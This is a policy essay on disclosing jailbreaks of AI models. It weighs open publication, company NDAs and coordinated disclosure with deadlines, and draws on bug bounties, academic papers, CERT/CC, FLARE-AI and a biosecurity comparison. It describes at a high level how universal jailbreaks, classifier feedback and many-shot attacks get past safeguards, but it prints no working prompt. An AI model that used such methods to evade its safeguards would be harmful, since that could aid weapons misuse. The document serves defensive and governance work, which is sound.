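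People can exercise a right to know a tool's limits without seeing a working prompt, though. They would need the prompt to exercise a right to control the tool, but that right does not normally extend to using the tool against others. I find this argument persuasive for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, and very weak for one that makes it explain how to make a biological weapon.

**Skilled attackers can use other models.** Pliny says that any "seasoned attacker is gonna very quickly just switch models". Latent Space adds that locking down one company's model is futile when open-source models are close behind. If so, withholding a jailbreak from the public does not protect anyone from the most dangerous attackers.

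But amateurs are more likely than skilled attackers to benefit from a published prompt, because they can copy in seconds a jailbreak they could not have found alone. Switching to another model also sets an attacker back if that model is less capable. Advocates of publishing can answer that an amateur who needs to copy a prompt will probably lack the other skills that serious harm requires. Whether that is true depends on the subject and on how good the model is, so the answer may hold for some jailbreaks but not others.

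The first and third arguments mostly support publishing that a jailbreak exists and what class it belongs to. The other three, if they succeed, can justify publishing the prompt. None of the five gives much reason to publish the harmful output, since a finder can show that the jailbreak works with a redacted screenshot. A complete dataset may still include the output, because records of successful attacks often contain the model's answer.

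### Academic papers

For academics, a result that nobody can repeat is hard to trust, and testing a new defense requires existing attacks. JailbreakBench, a widely used academic benchmark, accepts attacks only from people willing to release them, according to Maple and colleagues. Lent and colleagues add that published code saves time for defenders, who are usually busy with other work. Attackers have a strong incentive to rebuild an attack from its description even without the code.

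The best-known example of open publication is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which described an automated way to generate jailbreaks. Before publishing, Zou and colleagues told the companies hosting the closed models they had studied, and they expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result. They then disclosed the research in full, arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team would have found it eventually. Since jailbreaks written by hand were already widespread, they judged the added harm to be small "for the time being".

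The companies heard before the public did, so this was not full disclosure in the old mailing-list sense. It was not quite coordinated disclosure either, because the paper mentions no agreed date and no fix for the underlying weakness, which the researchers doubted anyone could fully repair. They also described their judgment about harm as temporary, since they expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own. A researcher who cites the paper as a precedent today would need to make that judgment again.

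The original 2023 jailbreak method has stayed useful longer than its published examples. Rando (2025) notes in *do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts) that researchers still use it to measure how robust a model is, in preference to its slightly improved successors. Rando mainly argues that most of the papers on those successors were not worth writing. In Rando's view, too many papers report a success rate a few points higher against a known weakness, when researchers could be looking for new weaknesses in defenses that are supposed to be strong. Some colleagues replied that even minor papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see those people work on more promising problems. If Rando is right, the usual academic case for openness applies to far fewer papers than the field produces.

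Researchers also justify publishing a jailbreak by pointing out that it is already public. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares certain jailbreaks to coercive control in human relationships, reproduces the text of one because the analysis depends on its wording. The jailbreak's creator had already taken public credit for it, and according to the paper, such prompts circulate freely among jailbreakers but are little studied elsewhere. This is a sound reason to reprint a jailbreak that is already public, but it doesn't justify publishing a new one.

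#### What conferences require

Security conferences have begun to regulate these choices. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated to cover 2026) compares the ethics rules of six conferences. All six reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require every paper to have an ethics section. USENIX also asks authors to weigh the benefits and harms to everyone affected, explain why they went ahead, and describe how they have reduced the risks or list the ones that remain.

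None of the six conferences requires coordinated disclosure from every paper. Four encourage it or require it in certain cases, typically when the authors have found a vulnerability. The other two, IEEE EuroS&P and ACM AsiaCCS, have no such rule. Authors therefore have a lot of room to decide whether a finding calls for disclosure. *ADVERSA* did not report its jailbreaks to any of the three companies before publication, on the grounds that the general class was well known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

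#### How often academics tell developers

Two studies have looked at what researchers report, although neither looked at jailbreak papers specifically. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 (51%) did not discuss ethics at all. They found no usable code for 36% of the papers. Those papers met neither standard, since they didn't report warning a vendor or give other defenders the means to test their own systems.

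The zero overstates the problem. The researchers searched for papers on attacks such as hidden backdoors and the reconstruction of private data, but not on jailbreaks. Many of the attacks were on old models or small ones that the authors had trained themselves, so there was nobody to warn. But the papers on attacks against newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, also did not state whether the authors had told the company.

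Happe and Cito studied 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Nine of them (17%) got past a model's safeguards on purpose, and none of those nine reported telling the model's developer. Half of the 54 released either their code or their attack prompts, while four withheld their code or restricted access to it for security reasons. Although 57% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, only 15% described a concrete step to prevent it. Most of these papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so the figures are a baseline and can't show whether the rules work. Some researchers may also have warned a developer without mentioning it in their paper.

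Reporting a jailbreak to the developer is not always easy. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, and very few accepted reports of jailbreaks. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a team's attempts to report a jailbreak to three companies. The team emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again in May, and received no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual researchers at addresses listed on Anthropic's papers, who promised to pass the report on. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded the findings to the responsible teams. The team also reported the problem to Google twice through Gemini's feedback function, and the paper mentions no reply.

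Advocates of open publication can fairly cite this as a reason not to wait for developers. The team is nevertheless withholding its findings "for now" to give the companies time to respond, and has set no release date.

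## The case for keeping jailbreaks confidential

In its safety documents, Anthropic says it keeps jailbreaks confidential because it thinks a public jailbreak is the most likely way for someone to get an AI model's help with a CBRN weapon. That is a more serious reason than protecting a company's reputation, which is the motive open publishers suspect. Most of the written case for confidentiality comes from Anthropic. OpenAI has also demanded confidentiality since at least September 2025, when its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required an NDA without giving a reason. Google has explained its position at length, but it concluded instead that jailbreaks don't belong in a bounty at all.

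### The danger of a public jailbreak

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic treats jailbreaks that an amateur weapon-builder could find with a search engine as the main threat. The amateur could also discover a universal jailbreak themselves, buy one, steal the model, or take over the account of a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers. Anthropic considers these routes less of a threat because they take skill, money or luck that few attackers have.

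The four people who beat all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge each spent at least 33 hours on it. Anyone who reads a finished prompt online can skip most of that work. Supporters of confidentiality therefore consider a working jailbreak for weapons questions dangerous information, even if the post that reveals it contains nothing about weapons.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. One of the scale's four factors is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score on this factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, so posting a jailbreak can raise its severity rating.

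But a copied jailbreak may be less useful than this suggests. Participants who already had seven answers still needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from Anthropic's grader, and a real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right. The argument also covers only some jailbreaks, since Anthropic does not aim its strictest protections at narrow jailbreaks or at single facts that are commonly available.

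Anthropic treats software vulnerabilities very differently from jailbreaks. In the post that introduced the severity scale, it endorses the security profession's view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It doesn't explain why jailbreaks should be different, but one plausible reason is that thousands of administrators can act on a software advisory, while only the developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers. Publicizing a jailbreak may therefore help more attackers than defenders.

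### Why a blocked jailbreak can stay useful

A developer can block one prompt without removing the weakness behind it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that many of the universal jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for a known jailbreak may also stop some it has yet to discover. But if the fix misses some of them, attackers can use a description of the blocked jailbreak to look for the ones that still work.

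Repairs can also be slow. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks found by bounty participants and outside testers, but it admitted that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Between May 2025 and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak that beat its classifiers. This was better than its forecast, which allowed for one to be available on up to one day in five.

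A defender of confidentiality can argue that if the finders had all published after 45 days, as CERT/CC typically does, some of the jailbreaks might have come out while they still worked. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the report doesn't give the repair times.

### Test questions and classifier details

Besides knowing their own jailbreaks, participants in Anthropic's bounty see the harmful biology questions and may learn how the classifiers behave. Anthropic's only stated purpose for the NDA is "to protect Program confidentiality", which is circular, but its other documents suggest better purposes.

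Questions about what a weapon-builder most needs to know are sensitive because a list of them is a kind of guide. Designers of public biology tests already leave such material out. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, two well-known tests, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, omit the questions closest to the threats Anthropic worries about.

Some direct evidence suggests that details of the classifiers help an attacker. Anthropic let American and British government testers see the scores its classifiers gave their attempts. The testers used the scores to refine their attacks, and Anthropic reports that this sped up the discovery of weaknesses. A criminal with access to such scores could presumably do the same.

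Bug bounty participants may also see defenses before the public does. In 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to attack a safeguard it had not yet deployed, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic now generally runs a dedicated bounty before any significant change to its classifiers. A company would be reluctant to show unreleased defenses to outsiders who were free to describe them.

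Some details don't need to be confidential. For example, Anthropic has published a long list of which hacking tasks Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block and which they are meant to allow.

### Outbidding illicit buyers

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), bounties give hackers a reason to report what they find instead of exploiting it. But Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safeguards report that if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it pays, this "may undermine the efficacy of the bug bounty program". It therefore pays contractors to look for jailbreaks on black markets, and said it might raise its rewards if the market price was higher.

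In the report's calculation, a skilled finder who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward, then $26,000, would make $520 an hour. The February 2026 report gives a maximum reward of $45,000, although Anthropic's help page listed $35,000 in May 2026.

The bounty also makes jailbreaks harder to sell, because any buyer could report the jailbreak to Anthropic and try to claim the reward. A seller would have to find customers who will keep quiet, and a would-be terrorist would have to be one of them. Anthropic considers this combination unlikely.

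The evidence that the bounty works this way is thin, and it doesn't show that any finder chose the bounty over a criminal's offer. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part since May 2025, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that its contractors had found in the private forums they tried to enter. It conceded that there might have been none to find, or that the contractors might have failed to get into the right forums. Reviewing biology conversations after the fact might have revealed a secret jailbreak in use, but Anthropic had given this less priority because the results had not been actionable enough.

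### Silence before and after a fix

An NDA can cover the test questions and failed attempts as well as the single flaw that an embargo covers. It also gives the company a legal claim against anyone who breaks it. The company can then reuse its questions, show outsiders unreleased defenses, and keep a jailbreak quiet while it looks for related ones.

Confidentiality is easy to defend before a jailbreak is fixed, and supporters of coordinated disclosure also want finders to stay silent until then. But Anthropic's NDA also covers resolved jailbreaks, and Anthropic has not publicly explained why. The four arguments support confidentiality after a fix to very different degrees.

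The danger of the jailbreak itself mostly ends when it stops working. However, an old prompt may work again on a later model or after a classifier is retrained, and it may still work on a competitor's model. These risks justify retesting old jailbreaks and warning competitors before anyone publishes, but not withholding publication indefinitely.

The argument about related jailbreaks still applies after a fix. If a developer has blocked one prompt but not the underlying weakness, publishing the prompt could help attackers for months, and some weaknesses may never be fully fixed. But the argument weakens as the developer replaces its models and classifiers. It also gives little reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, when the company learned of it, or how long the repair took.

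Test questions can stay sensitive indefinitely, particularly if the company reuses them. But a finder can usually describe a jailbreak without them, so the company can permanently ban finders from revealing the questions without doing the same for the jailbreak.

The point about illicit buyers is a reason to pay finders, but not to require their silence. A finder who needs money will prefer $35,000 from Anthropic to nothing, whether or not they can give a talk about the jailbreak next year. Google has run its bounties for ordinary flaws on this principle. It requires finders to give it time to fix the flaws, but *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) sums up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence".

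### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google doesn't apply that policy to jailbreaks, because it doesn't buy them. When it extended its rewards to generative AI in October 2023, it published a table of what would qualify. The table included hidden instructions that changed a victim's account, but excluded factual errors and jailbreaks that produced forbidden content "in your own session". Google directed people who found these to its existing, separate channel for content complaints.

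Brown and Jaycox, a Google security engineer and a policy lawyer, explained in December 2024 why Google's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks. They wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all could be impossible. They accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, said Google was reconsidering the exclusion, and announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

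Google launched a dedicated AI reward program in October 2025, with payments of up to $20,000, and again excluded jailbreaks. The company said that such a program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). According to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, the feedback button inside each product is better because it records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

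Meta's bounties were also limited to privacy and security issues in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

Google is right that the details its feedback button records would help staff reproduce reports. Brown and Jaycox describe some that staff couldn't reproduce, even with clear video evidence. But this isn't a reason to keep jailbreaks out of a bounty, since Brown and Jaycox also wrote that Google would explore ways to collect such details for bounty reports.

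The point about sessions is weaker. It makes sense for account security, but the victims of a biological weapon may never have used the chatbot.

Anthropic and OpenAI have found ways to limit the problem of duplicate submissions, which any bounty faces. They set a fixed list of questions, reserve their top rewards for jailbreaks that work across the list, and make the final decision themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5 contest avoided most disputes by offering its full prize only to the first winner. These rules leave a lot to the companies' discretion, but they show that a jailbreak bounty can work.

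Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond to the claim about infinite jailbreaks by arguing that some defenses can block a whole class from a few examples. In its safeguards report, Anthropic describes a test of one such method, citing a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming in half by date. Language models wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the older half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. Attacks from the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%.

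The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and an hour or two to evaluate, though deploying such a classifier could take days. It also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share it wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

This counters the claim that a developer would have to block an endless series of prompts one by one. It doesn't show that a few examples are enough, since Anthropic used thousands. Both halves also came from the same red-teaming effort, so the newer attacks may have resembled the older ones. Anthropic expects some future jailbreaks to get around such training entirely. A developer can still learn a lot from a report of one jailbreak, even though Google is probably right that nobody can fix them all.

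Google's position doesn't support secrecy either. Someone who finds a Gemini jailbreak doesn't sign any agreement, and Google gives them little reason to wait before publishing.

### The comparison with biosecurity

Biologists have argued about whether to publish dangerous details for much longer than AI researchers have. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. That December, a US government advisory panel of experts recommended that journals publish the general findings but omit the details needed to repeat the work.

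The restriction did not last. Officials wanted to send the full papers only to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but couldn't set up a system for this in time. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers were published with their methods by the end of June.

A case from 2013 is closer to what Anthropic does. Scientists at California's health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence is now public.

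The comparison with the ferret experiments holds best before a jailbreak has been fixed. In both fields, researchers can announce a result without the details that would let others repeat it, and nobody can take those details back once they are out. The case for withholding is even stronger for a jailbreak in one respect, because copying a prompt takes seconds, while repeating the ferret experiments would take a laboratory and years of training.

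The biological precedent gives little support to an NDA that covers jailbreaks that have already been fixed. A jailbreak loses most of its value once the developer blocks it, whereas a dangerous virus stays dangerous after scientists describe it. The California scientists withheld their sequence because there was no treatment, so the equivalent for a jailbreak would be to withhold it until there is a reliable fix, then publish.

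The two fields also differ in who decides. The panel that reviewed the flu papers had not done the research and had no product to protect. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties, the company whose safeguard failed decides what the public may learn about the failure. But AI companies should find selective sharing much easier than the flu officials did, because the details of a jailbreak might need to reach a dozen developers, while the flu papers could have mattered to laboratories and health ministries worldwide.

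### Unchecked safeguards and unwarned competitors

When jailbreaks are kept confidential, outsiders cannot check whether a company's safeguards work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that nobody can tell which reports OpenAI's safety bounty has accepted, or why. The public has to trust the company's own account, which can be wrong.

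Anthropic was wrong in February 2026 when it rated the risk that its models would contribute to a biological or chemical catastrophe as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap involved about 50,000 people. The same setting turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations.

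Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It disclosed the problem itself in August and changed its February rating from very low to low. Publishing jailbreaks would not have exposed this gap, because the contractors didn't need a jailbreak. But the episode shows that a developer can sincerely misjudge its own safeguards while outsiders have no way to correct it.

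Confidential testing by outsiders is a partial answer. The government testers who saw Anthropic's classifier scores didn't have to publish a jailbreak to find weaknesses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, independent experts can test a company's safeguards rigorously without telling criminals how to beat them. The public still learns only what the testers and the company decide to release. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report and did not.

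Confidentiality is hardest to defend when it stops people from warning other developers. Anthropic's rule against revealing jailbreaks outside the program makes no exception for warning a competitor whose model has the same weakness. A private warning would not make the jailbreak public, and it could leave out the test questions and any details of Anthropic's classifiers. If a universal jailbreak is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, leaving it unfixed on another company's model is also dangerous.

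## The case for coordinated disclosure with an end date

A third group wants to adapt coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks, with a private warning to every affected developer and a publication date that no developer can postpone forever. Its members agree with Anthropic that nobody should post a working jailbreak for weapons questions on social media. But they object to NDAs that never expire and to rules that stop a finder from warning a second company.

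They disagree about what should be published at the end, though, and much of the infrastructure they propose is new or doesn't exist yet.

### A 60-day limit in practice

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and goes public within 60 days (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, 2026). It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and safeguard weaknesses related to biological or hacking capabilities as security vulnerabilities. It handles most other bad behavior, such as flattery or manipulation, case by case, because developers may have no feasible fix and the public may be better off hearing about it at once.

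Transluce may still withhold details after 60 days if they would help someone make CBRN materials. It may tell developers more than it tells the public, and it may keep back some of the attack prompts to check later whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples. If a flaw probably affects other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too.

Two of the policy's exceptions let Transluce skip advance notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. But if Transluce has signed an NDA to get special access to a model, the NDA takes priority over the deadline.

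### What reformers ask of developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) makes the broadest set of proposals. Its 34 authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, summarize its three main recommendations.

The first is for finders to use a standard report, so that a developer gets the same basic facts each time. The report would name the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and identify any company policy the flaw violates.

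The second is for developers to build proper programs to receive these reports. Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate. They want a form that lets finders stay anonymous and communicate with the developer while the developer works on a fix. They also want safe harbor for finders who follow the rules, and they want developers to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, including safety problems that ordinary security bounties exclude.

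The third is a new Disclosure Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for reports of AI flaws. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including the model's developer and companies that build apps on the model, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply much the same thinking specifically to jailbreaks. They want developers to make four changes immediately:

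- **Limited NDAs.** An NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could describe their work at a high level once there is a fix or a reasonable period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **A published rubric.** Developers would explain what makes a jailbreak severe, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply the same standard. Ideally, finders could appeal to an independent expert.
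- **Year-round channels.** Programs would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to collect one kind of attack.
- **Regular sharing.** Developers would routinely exchange data on jailbreaks and on the defenses that work against them.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the submissions with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. (CNAS would have government take in reports.)

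This proposal is much less radical than its criticism of NDAs might suggest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA keep the working prompt secret even after a fix, whereas Project Zero publishes the full technical details of a software flaw. Pliny asked Anthropic for the actual attempts, so the proposed clearinghouse would give him less than he wanted. The public would learn that a jailbreak existed, roughly what kind it was, and how the developer responded.

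Two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), took a more cautious position in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025. They consider how far the disclosure methods of software security can help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they suggest principles for both paid and unpaid programs, drawing partly on the institute's experience of judging a red-teaming competition.

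Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the principles. A developer should clearly define what counts as success, look for weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The NCSC and the institute welcomed the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had launched. They also warned that a developer needs good basic security first, that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

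The two bodies support programs that let outsiders report jailbreaks. This doesn't mean they support publishing jailbreaks, though the magazine's headline is easy to misread that way. The open questions they listed include how public such programs should be and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. They agree with the reformers about reporting, but nothing in the article indicates that they have endorsed an end date.

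### FLARE-AI, one form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is the most concrete step toward a clearinghouse so far. This open-source website turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can send it to several organizations at once. Several of the people behind *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* helped build it, and it opened to the public as a demo on 1 July 2026.

#### What the team learned before building it

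Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *FLARE-AI* by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. The others belonged to security coordinators such as CERT/CC and to organizations that collect reports of AI failures.

The 12 systems had little in common. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks security problems, had 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, eight had a process for sharing reports with other organizations, and nine had some route to publication. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, although recipients told the team they needed this information to prioritize reports.

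These counts make the situation look better for jailbreaks than it is. The Anthropic and Google systems compared are their security programs, which exclude most or all jailbreaks, so their routes to publication don't help someone who has found a jailbreak. The team also looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public and Anthropic started its cyber program.

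Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest came from groups such as CERT/CC, bug bounty platforms and child safety organizations. Some of the security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

Finders said that a long form would put people off, while developers wanted to know the exact model version, how the finder had accessed it, and the finder's country, which affects some legal duties. The team settled on a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required, that hides questions that don't apply.

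#### From the form to CERT/CC

Suppose the finder with the universal biology jailbreak, who has signed no NDA, tries FLARE-AI instead of approaching Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately.

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder answers no, yes and no. (If the last answer were yes, the form would stop and direct them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.)
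2. The finder names the three models and describes the problem and its likely effects. They can add instructions for reproducing it, how often it works, and when they plan to publish.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report that the recipients' software can read. The finder can download it without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store a copy centrally.
4. The site suggests recipients based on the answers, in this case the three developers and a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The finder can change the selection before sending.

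If the report goes to CERT/CC, it arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating responses to software flaws. Experts from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security then review the report, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build on the affected models. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note.

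From there, the process is the one CERT/CC has long used for software. CERT/CC has already published a note this way about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. FLARE-AI's main contribution is that the finder doesn't need to know CERT/CC exists. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to had not heard of CERT/CC, and many did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own channels.

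#### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI can prepare a report for dozens of organizations, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few, including CERT/CC. Its leaders wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) that they were still working to make delivery fully operational. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not necessarily mean they have agreed to act on reports of jailbreaks.

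The team does not appear to have published how many people have used FLARE-AI since July, or whether any report sent through it has led to a fix. For now, it is evidence that a shared form is feasible and that CERT/CC is willing to take reports from it. It hasn't yet solved the problem Barton-Cooper had with xAI, which was getting a developer to reply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

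Some developers can already warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, without involving the finder or the public. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among them.

All the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, attempts by outsiders to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a weakness that members may share. Sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

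Little is known about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that this helped them improve their models' security. The word "repositories" suggests whole collections of jailbreaks rather than occasional warnings. But outsiders can't tell whether or when a jailbreak reported to Anthropic would reach OpenAI. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, and so could not find out how it would be enforced.

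Companies had an obvious commercial motive for one reported use of the channel. The blog post *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models. The source is weak, but its account fits Piao and colleagues' finding, from vendors' policies, that companies were much more willing to accept reports of model extraction than of jailbreaks.

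The Forum has acknowledged that the arrangement needs work. In an issue brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum has also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Such a scale would make it easier for members to agree on which ones are urgent.

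A private channel between companies could get warnings to competitors if members use it promptly. It can't replace coordinated disclosure, because it excludes the finder and doesn't require publication. Developers outside the Forum may get no warning. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter for people who run disclosure programs, argued in May 2026 that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". On that view, a channel limited to six companies is too small.

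### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with a fix, but it's often hard to tell whether a jailbreak has been fixed, because the same prompt can fail several times and then work. The success rates that Longpre and Appel want in each report would help. Suppose a jailbreak succeeded in 60 out of 100 attempts before the fix and in none out of 100 afterwards. That's a large improvement, but the true success rate may not be zero. When *n* independent attempts all fail, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*, which here is 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

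In practice, the developer might ban the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt. But the tester has checked only the reported wording, and a slightly different version may still work, so it makes sense for Transluce to keep some prompts back. If a developer has seen 20 examples and the jailbreak still works with 20 unseen ones, the developer has blocked the examples without fixing the weakness.

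One way to avoid this problem is to set an end date that doesn't depend on the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders speak publicly once there is a fix or a reasonable period has passed, so a developer couldn't silence them indefinitely by insisting that the fix was unfinished. However, some jailbreaks would become public while they still worked. Publishing only a general description reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since attackers can now use software to turn published methods into working attacks.

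In April 2024, Anthropic published a jailbreak before it had a complete fix. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* described an attack that worked on Anthropic's own models and on those of other companies. Anthropic had briefed other developers in confidence and put some defenses in place, but was still working on more. It said it published because the attack was simple, somebody else would probably discover it soon, and telling more researchers would speed up a solution. It also said it hoped for a culture in which developers and researchers shared such attacks openly.

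This is close to what the reformers want, and it's hard to reconcile with an NDA that covers even resolved jailbreaks. But Anthropic also argued in 2024 that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks. It has since decided that its newer models need much stronger protection against misuse for CBRN weapons, so it could decide differently about a biology jailbreak today without contradicting itself. The old reasoning still seems sound for jailbreaks that unlock less dangerous material.

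### Who sets the date

Reformers agree that the developer shouldn't have sole control over the embargo, but their proposals differ on who should control it and how long it should last.

| Arrangement | Who sets the date | How long the wait is | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC | Typically 45 days | A public note |
| Transluce | The finder | Generally no more than 60 days | The flaw, minus dangerous details |
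| Longpre and Appel's proposed center | The center | Decided for each sensitive flaw; developers can ask for more time | The report, after a delay |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | "Limited", with no set number of days | A high-level account |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other organizations' software | Anthropic | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | The flaw, with full details 30 days after a patch |

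If Anthropic's 2025 estimate of its repair times was right, a 45- or 60-day limit would allow enough time to fix many jailbreaks. It might not be enough for those that expose a fundamental weakness, which would be the most dangerous to publish early. A fixed limit is therefore less suitable for the most serious jailbreaks, unless somebody has the authority to extend it.

Extensions bring back the old problem of vendors who always want more time. Longpre and Appel would have the center decide whether to grant them. That seems better than leaving the decision to the developer, which would like to avoid embarrassment, or to the finder, who may want publicity. But the center would have to judge how long a repair should take inside a company whose systems it can't see. Published statistics on repair times would help, because the center could compare a developer's request with how long others had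 needed to fix similar jailbreaks.

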